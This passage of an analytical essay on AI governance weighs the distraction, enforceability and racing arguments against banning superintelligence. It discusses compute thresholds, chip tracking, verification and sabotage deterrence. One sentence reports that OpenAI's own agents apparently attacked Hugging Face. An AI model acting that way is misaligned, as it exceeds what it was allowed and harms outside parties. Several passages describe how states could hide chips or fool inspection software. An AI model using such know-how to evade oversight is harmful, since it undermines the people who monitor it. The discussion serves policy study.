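Some critics think that even discussing extinction does harm, because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and reproducing bias. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who put their money into AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally:

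1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk, in the same period that he signed bills against deepfakes.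 They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent extinction.

Their evidence about politicians dates from before 2026. Catastrophic risk has received far more attention since then, so competition for legislators' time may be stiffer now. If talk of extinction did crowd out work on bias, that would be a reason to divide attention better, but it wouldn't make extinction less likely.

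Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how much people worried about each kind of risk. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

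This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to spend. But reading a few headlines is different from months of heavy coverage. The experiments also measured only the public's worries, while the Distraction Argument is about legislators and regulators too. Committee hearings and agency budgets are limited, so a bill devoted only to superintelligence could still displace one on privacy. A duty to report accidents or submit to audits is less open to this objection, because the same inspectors could look for both bias and dangerous capabilities.

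## The argument that rules cannot be enforced

Someone who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous can still think that a law against it would achieve nothing. To work, a law has to specify what it forbids, and officials have to be able to catch the people who break it. Critics argue that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it, that any simpler test would soon go out of date, and that determined developers could hide their computers and research. If the critics are right, *r*, the share of the risk that a rule removes, is close to zero, and the rule isn't worth having however great the danger.

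### Defining what to ban

Dean Ball and Max Tegmark argued about the wording of a ban in a 2025 podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball asked listeners to imagine an AI that has solved the open problems of mathematics, does a century of science in a decade, and is a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily be dangerous, but many plausible definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He fears that in practice legislators would ban whatever model comes two generations after the current one.

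Researchers haven't agreed on a test for superintelligence, and a test of a finished system would come too late. A law therefore needs a substitute measure that officials can check earlier.

Tegmark cited the ban on child labour as a precedent, but Ball considers child labour far easier to police. Mowshowitz agrees that it is easier but doubts that this matters, because the principle is the same. That seems right if the question is whether to call for a ban, but somebody eventually has to enforce it. Child labour laws also had to rely on proxies. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, but the country had no general register of births, so surgeons certified that a child had the strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. The test was crude, and employers and parents got around it. Still, the surgeons could examine the child, whereas a ban on superintelligence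 would have to be enforced before there was a superintelligence to examine.

In the debate, Tegmark gave a better reply. He said that a law needn't define superintelligence at all, because it can list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. The company would then have to convince independent experts that its system won't cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects around 1960. A rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms would have been a poor response, since the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead require trials that measure all the side effects. (Tegmark said that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, and nearly all of the 10,000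 or so victims were born elsewhere, which helps his case.)

Ball observed that this is a licensing scheme, not a ban, and objected that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The aviation authority requires positive facts about a plane's parts, for instance that the turbine blades meet a chemical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the corresponding facts would be for a system that can do almost anything.

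Tegmark is right that the harms are easier to define than intelligence, but defining a harm doesn't provide a way to test for it. A drug company can start by giving a small dose to a few volunteers, but there is no equivalent for a system that could overthrow a government. Ball's objection is awkward for him, though, because if nobody can say what would show that a very capable system is safe, no such system can get a licence, and the scheme works as a ban.

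Ball prefers to regulate at physical points that are hard to avoid. For example, he favours requiring companies that synthesise genetic material to screen their orders, to guard against engineered viruses. AI also has a physical bottleneck, the specialised chips that developers use for training, and the most detailed proposal for a worldwide ban centres on those chips.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so under the next clause, officials must treat any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Similarly, police enforcing drink-driving laws have to show only that a driver had too much alcohol in their blood, not that the driver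 would have crashed.

### A limit on operations

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of operations in a training run (FLOP), which is much easier to estimate in advance. It also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would break this rule by accident.

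The two limits fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity, so 16 chips manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × ½ = 8 × 10¹⁵

operations a second. Dividing the size of a run by this rate gives the time that someone with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
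| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | Two weeks to four years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over four years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over five months |

A cheat could therefore pass the lower limit undetected but would need years to reach the upper one. The drafters' estimates are shorter, at a week for the lower limit and two years for the upper. They assume the chips use less precise arithmetic, as a cheat's presumably would, which makes them run about twice as fast.

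The last row looks like a weak spot. The drafters set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone with half a million dollars could download one and reach the limit in about five months, or half that with the faster arithmetic, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

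The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and some models from 2025 already exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters set the limit low partly because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because they expect any fixed number to become outdated.

### How the limit erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The drafters cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the factor is *k*, the number of years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 10²⁵ FLOP today is

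*t* = ln 10 / ln *k*.

For *k* = 3, this gives 2.1 years. If AI systems took over more of the research and raised *k* to 6, the time would fall to about 15 months, and at *k* = 60 to less than seven months. The last two rates are only illustrations of how quickly a threshold could fail if research sped up.

The limit on chips weakens in the same way. To prevent the same abilities, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year and monitor ever smaller clusters. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The drafters accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this went on. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

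Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A gradual decline would give governments time to adjust the limits, but a jump might not.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the threshold in the US executive order on AI. She concluded that such thresholds were based more on beliefs about future dangers than on evidence about existing systems, and would probably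 fail to reduce risk.

Much of Hooker's criticism has held up. Models now gain a good deal of their ability from reasoning for longer before they answer, and a count of training operations misses this entirely. The MIRI drafters list the same trend among their own worries. But her argument works better against using compute to measure danger than against using it as a tripwire. Smoke alarms measure danger badly, since burnt toast sets them off, but people still install them because they accept some false alarms. Failing to catch dangerous models is a more serious problem, and a compute threshold that nobody lowers will miss more of them every year.

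Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Keeping pace with a threefold improvement each year would mean cutting the upper limit from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ within two years. Each cut would cover more harmless work and require inspectors to find smaller clusters. A limit set in a national statute might be even harder to keep current, because legislators would have to vote on every change.

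### Finding the chips

Limits are useful only if governments can check them. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips and bring them into declared sites. The drafters think that a data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, so they admit that the limit of 16 would be a challenge.

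Most of the work would be ordinary policing. Governments could require owners to report their chips, go through suppliers' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together. They judge that physical inspections could begin at once, with inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none left.

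A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply received within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Countries would then not have to let foreigners into their data centres. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better protection against tampering first.

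New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry complicates monitoring, though the drafters still consider it quite feasible.

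The main difficulty is chips that a government hides before the first count. A state could declare 99% of its chips and still hide enough to be dangerous, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 hidden H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if tracking of new chips worked, but better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful.

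### Checking what the chips do

The draft would let people go on using existing AI systems, so inspectors have to distinguish running a finished model from training a new one. One difference is that chips communicate more during training. They constantly exchange adjustments to the model's billions of numbers, while a finished language model only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would require physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing equipment.

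Inspectors could also check an operator's records of what every chip did by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only 2.3 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours over a year. They would also have to do this for many sites at once, since a cheating operator could spread a run among them.

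In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues judge that the checks based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested.

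If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, about 1.6% of violations would escape them all. With only the three layers that are nearly ready, 12.5% would escape. Even this may be too optimistic, because whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on somebody talking. A state that could keep its staff loyal and quiet might defeat all three at once.

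Estimates of how long the technical checks would take to develop vary with how secure they have to be. Scher and Thiergart think developers could spend under two years designing and testing one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They could then add it to existing chips. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls inside chips that could withstand a capable state. Installing them would take another one to four years, depending on whether engineers could retrofit old chips or had to wait for new ones. The total is three to nine years from when serious work starts, and in late 2025 the drafters knew of no significant progress. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or have the chips switched off.

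Existing models might also do dangerous work without any new training. The drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could mostly ignore what people used them for. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but it is much harder to defend now that Claude, by Anthropic's own estimate, leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. If models can do such research, inspectors have to monitor what models are working on, not only whether someone is training them. The drafters acknowledge that such monitoring would require much more intrusive controls and might become impossible.

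### Policing research

Because better algorithms gradually weaken every limit on chips, the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider this one necessary.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, examines how governments could enforce the draft. Scher notes that around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time, came from work that used less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher calls this amount of computing "effectively undetectable", and the draft lets anyone own twice as much without monitoring.

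But researchers also have to test their ideas. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group would eventually want to test its methods on a big cluster, which inspectors can watch. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. The review would make a secret idea hard to use, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from having one.

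The number of people to watch is also manageable, at least for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Large teams are hard to keep quiet. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, a team of 199, the number of authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, would produce at least one report with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 86%.

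For a team of five, the chance is only 5%. Rewards could make reports more likely. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families as well.

Scher lists 28 possible checks. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up. Companies already use software to review code for bugs, and inspectors could adapt it to look for banned research, but they would need to be sure that the company had given the software all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Methods for proving which data someone used to train a model still need more research, and nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that they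 work for screening.

The ban could cause a long delay even if a good deal of cheating went undetected. Most researchers want legal jobs, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses, with heavy caveats, that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Suppose it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion. The yearly improvement would fall from a factor of 3 to 3^0.1, or about 1.12, and it would take about 21 years instead of two before a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 10²⁵ FLOP today. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on might be the most talented or the best funded.

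AI systems that can do research would undermine this calculation. A model doesn't need a salary, has no family who could be offered asylum, and can run in a thousand places at once. Scher points out that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs only chips. The checks closest to ready depend on people, so they would weaken while the technical ones were still under development. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than would be acceptable with people, but only the systems they knew about.

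### Secret state projects

How much these gaps matter depends on who is trying to cheat. Scher considers known companies, less well-funded independent researchers, and governments with secret data centres. Companies are the easiest to police because they have offices, payrolls and large electricity bills, and they generally obey the law. Independent researchers may escape notice, but they will probably make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, because a government could use them to run both experiments and AI researchers out of sight.

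The draft treaty would give international inspectors access to a suspicious site within 24 hours of a request, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto a search of its own territory. This makes the rule weakest against the two countries most able to break it, although a veto would look suspicious and the other country would still have its spies and satellites.

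Most laws work well enough if they catch most offenders. Speed limits save lives even though many drivers ignore them. A ban on superintelligence has to meet a higher standard, because a single secret success could be a catastrophe for everyone. The objection is strongest here, and no paper on verification claims to answer it completely. Still, a government that wanted to cheat would have to work with fewer chips, fewer experts and the constant risk of discovery. Even a ban that eventually failed could therefore delay superintelligence by years, though the value of that delay would depend on how people used the time.

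The objection is much weaker against national rules for known developers. To enforce an audit requirement, a licensing scheme or a pause on the largest training runs, the American government would mostly need powers over a handful of companies whose data centres it can already find. These companies could move abroad or conceal a training run, but banks can also conceal loans, and governments still supervise banks.

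The MIRI drafters concede that technical progress could defeat their agreement. They believe it would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warn that more capable models or new development methods could make it less effective. They admit that the agreement would not hold if someone succeeded in developing a different kind of AI that needed far fewer chips. They also foresee a point at which world leaders would have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

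Whether rules can be enforced therefore depends partly on timing. In 2025 the drafters could count on dangerous AI needing thousands of expensive chips and hundreds of rare experts. Each year of progress reduces both numbers, so a government that waits for clearer evidence of danger may get it only after it has lost the means to enforce the rules. Acting early would let it use these bottlenecks while they last, but it would have to rely on inspectors and informants for several years while engineers tried to develop better methods.

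## The argument that rivals would build it anyway

Even a government that could enforce a ban at home might refuse to pass one, because other countries would be free to carry on. This argument accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and has four steps:

1. The first country to control a superintelligence will be able to dominate the rest.
2. If the United States stops, another country, probably China, will carry on and get there first.
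3. So American restraint would leave the danger in place and give up the lead.
4. So the United States should not stop.

People use this argument against much more than bans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has cited the race with China even to oppose rules on copyrighted material. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

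### The race as a game

A small game shows what the argument depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or stop. Winning is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 0, and if both stop, each gets 0.5. If both race, each wins half the time. If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both countries at −4, whoever built it. (Here *p* assumes that someone builds it.)

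A country that races alone gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −4 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 5*p*. The other values are calculated the same way.

| What the country and its rival do | Value to the country | If *p* = 2% | If *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival stops | 1 − 5*p* | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 4.5*p* | 0.41 | −0.4 |
| It stops, the rival races | −4*p* | −0.08 | −0.8 |

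If a rival races, a country does better to race too at any *p* below 1, because if it stops alone, it still faces the danger and gives up its chance of winning.

Against a rival that stops, racing pays only if 1 − 5*p* is more than 0.5, so only if *p* is below 10%. Below that threshold, the two countries are stuck in the same collective action problem as rival AI companies. Above it, neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt, but each will still race if it expects the other to. If a country thinks its rival will stop with probability *t*, it should stop too when

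*t* > (1 − *p*)/(9*p*).

If *p* is 20%, it needs to be at least 44% confident in its rival. If *p* is 50%, 11% is enough. So the argument depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how far the two countries can trust each other, not only on whether China might race.

Yudkowsky and Soares put *p* close to 1. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that a reckless state might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great power. Racing is also the better choice in the game at those odds, since racing alone is worth 0.75 when *p* is 5%. They reply that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would support a treaty out of fear for their own lives. Leaders who share their view may well do so, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's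 panel put the chance of catastrophe this century at only 10%, even if progress is rapid.

The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. If a catastrophe is worth −*K*, the threshold against a rival that stops is 0.5/(1 + *K*). A country that sets *K* at 49 should then race only if *p* is below 1%. If a country thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, *K* is zero and the threshold rises to 50%. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast it with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

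### How racing changes the danger

The game treats *p* as fixed, but *p* probably rises when rivals are in a hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. How tempting this is depends on its enmity, *e*, which is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

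1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

Suppose *μ* is 1, so that dropping all precautions makes up for the widest possible gap in capability. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and 80% with five. With two teams only half as hostile, the chance is zero. If two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a narrow lead cuts precautions to stay ahead. Treaty inspections could therefore increase the risk, since inspectors who check for cheating may also reveal which team is ahead.

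The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, and teams in this model can't choose to stop. But the effect of haste matters to the first game. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when one country builds superintelligence alone and 20% when both race, then stopping while the rival races is worth −4 × 0.1 = −0.4, the same as racing (0.5 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.4). If competition raised the danger any further, stopping alone would be the better choice. However, an American who expects China to be more careless than the United States can use the same kind of arithmetic to argue for racing.

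Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Rivals could steal the winning model, sabotage it, or copy its abilities by training on its answers (distillation). Reckless development might also leave no country in control. They therefore lower the value of racing alone to that of a mutual halt. Under their revised payoffs, a country still does better to race if its rival races. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to, but an advocate of racing needs only a low *t*.

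### The United States and China

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the two countries were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between the countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They warned that a country could start a race by assuming that one was already under way.

China's plans are ambitious but don't clearly show a race to build superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for how widely people and businesses use the technology. In 2025 President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In November 2026 he called on China and the United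 States to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. China does not offer to stop building superintelligence in any of these statements. They also suit a country that is behind, because shared technology would help it catch up.

It is unclear how far China trails the United States in AI. Trump claimed in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The gap is larger among open-weight models. On an index that Artificial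 Analysis compiles from many tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best open-weight model, a difference of about 12 points that doesn't convert neatly into months.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

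They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. There Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

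Trump's reluctance makes sense in the game if he thinks the danger is small. Suppose the United States would win a race 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.8 − 4.8*p* to the United States, which is better than a mutual halt if *p* is below about 6%. If both countries are equally likely to win, both prefer the halt at any *p* above zero. A lead therefore makes a deal less attractive to the country whose consent matters most.

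The two countries also have little trust in each other. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denies China the computing power to build frontier models. Amodei asked for both in his September essay, which the Global Times called a "Cold War playbook".

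### Treaties between rivals

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason. Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

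These precedents are encouraging, but both superpowers kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban on superintelligence would require each country to give up a possible source of dominance before either had it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer comparison, because it bans a whole class of weapon. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but built the weapons anyway, secretly expanding a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

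Yet the United States lost little by its restraint. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and Soviet cheating did not give Moscow dominance, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The same amount of cheating on a superintelligence treaty could be disastrous if the first superintelligence gave its owner decisive power. The precedent therefore supports the race argument only to the extent that that argument's first premise is true.

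The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspections, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that member states had declared. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors destroyed the weapons it declared, but according to international investigators it used sarin again in 2017. The treaty was much less effective against weapons that Syria hid or made later.

Countries failed again in November 2026 to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries at a UN conference in Geneva wanted such rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the forum needs unanimity. The delegates settled for two more years of talks about rules that may be optional. Militaries already use AI to pick targets and guide drones, so a ban would require them to give up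 something they value.

This is a bad sign for limits on hacking or military planning by AI, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, because a weapon that its owner can't control has little military value. A deal between Washington and Beijing also wouldn't need the consent of every country represented in Geneva.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues offer an alternative to both racing and a treaty. They think a moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would keep going itself. They also reject an American Manhattan Project, since China wouldn't stand by while the United States either won the race or lost control of its AI. They expect each country to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at dominance, and they call this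 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The threats escalate in stages. A state first spies on a rival's project, then covertly tampers with its data or training, then openly launches cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes come later and are, in their view, probably unnecessary. Defence is hard because nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

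Deterrence makes racing alone less attractive. If *p* is 2%, racing against a rival that stops is worth 0.9. Suppose successful sabotage reduces that to 0.3. Racing is then better than stopping only if sabotage succeeds less than two thirds of the time. A credible threat of sabotage could therefore restrain even a government that considers superintelligence fairly safe, which a treaty based on shared fear could not do.

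Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves more study but see serious problems. Better algorithms don't depend on any one data centre, so sabotage could slow progress but not stop it for good. If companies learned to keep out hackers and spies, countries could sabotage them only with missiles, and a mistaken strike could lead to nuclear war. Countries might also train their AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. But a race also risks nuclear escalation, and the two philosophers can't determine which risk is greater.

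Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary bug. But a country that blames a bug will try again, and it won't learn to fear its rival. A country could also mistake an attack by AI agents for sabotage by a rival. OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A government whose data centre came under a similar attack might blame a rival state within hours, so the new channel for reporting incidents could matter more than its modest terms suggest.

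Force can also back a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow it as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strike is weak evidence that force could uphold a ban against China or the United States.

MAIM gives little support to people who want no limits. If it works, nobody builds a superintelligence for now, which is also what a ban is meant to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

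### Unilateral and reciprocal rules

The race argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. If Trump is right that the American lead is a year to 18 months, a two-year pause would erase it, provided that China kept its present pace. China might slow down, because developers there who copy American models would have nothing new to copy, but they probably wouldn't stop. The objection therefore applies to the Sanders bill, because its pause wouldn't wait for China.

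Many other national rules barely affect the lead. Companies required to report accidents lose almost no time. An audit that delays a release by four weeks shortens the lead by at most four weeks, and by less if the company is already training its next model. Rules that force companies to protect their models from theft would help the United States stay ahead. China also regulates its own companies, and since 2023 it has required a security assessment for many chatbots offered to the public.

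A reciprocal rule avoids the objection. Congress could pass a limit on training that takes effect only once China has adopted the same limit and inspectors can check compliance. If China refused, American companies would lose nothing. Such a law would still depend on verification, and each country might wait for the other to move first.

Following Nixon's example, the United States could begin by halting its largest training runs for three months, then resume them unless China had also halted its own. At worst, the United States would lose a quarter of a one-year lead. It could make the offer more attractive by promising to relax some of its chip controls, but China would then have more chips to use if it broke the agreement.

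## The argument that delay costs too much

Even a halt that every country observed would have a price. Superintelligence might cure diseases that have defeated human researchers, and people will go on dying of those diseases until somebody builds it. The argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence that worked as intended could cure disease, end poverty and help to protect people from other threats, such as war and engineered viruses.
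2. The later it arrives, the more people will die whom it could have saved.
3. Delay makes superintelligence only a little safer, so it costs more lives than it saves.
4. So governments should not delay it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it", according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that any slowdown "will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". Its writer asked whether anyone wants to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI could end. The second question is harder for him, because step 3 requires counting deaths on both sides.

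### The break-even point

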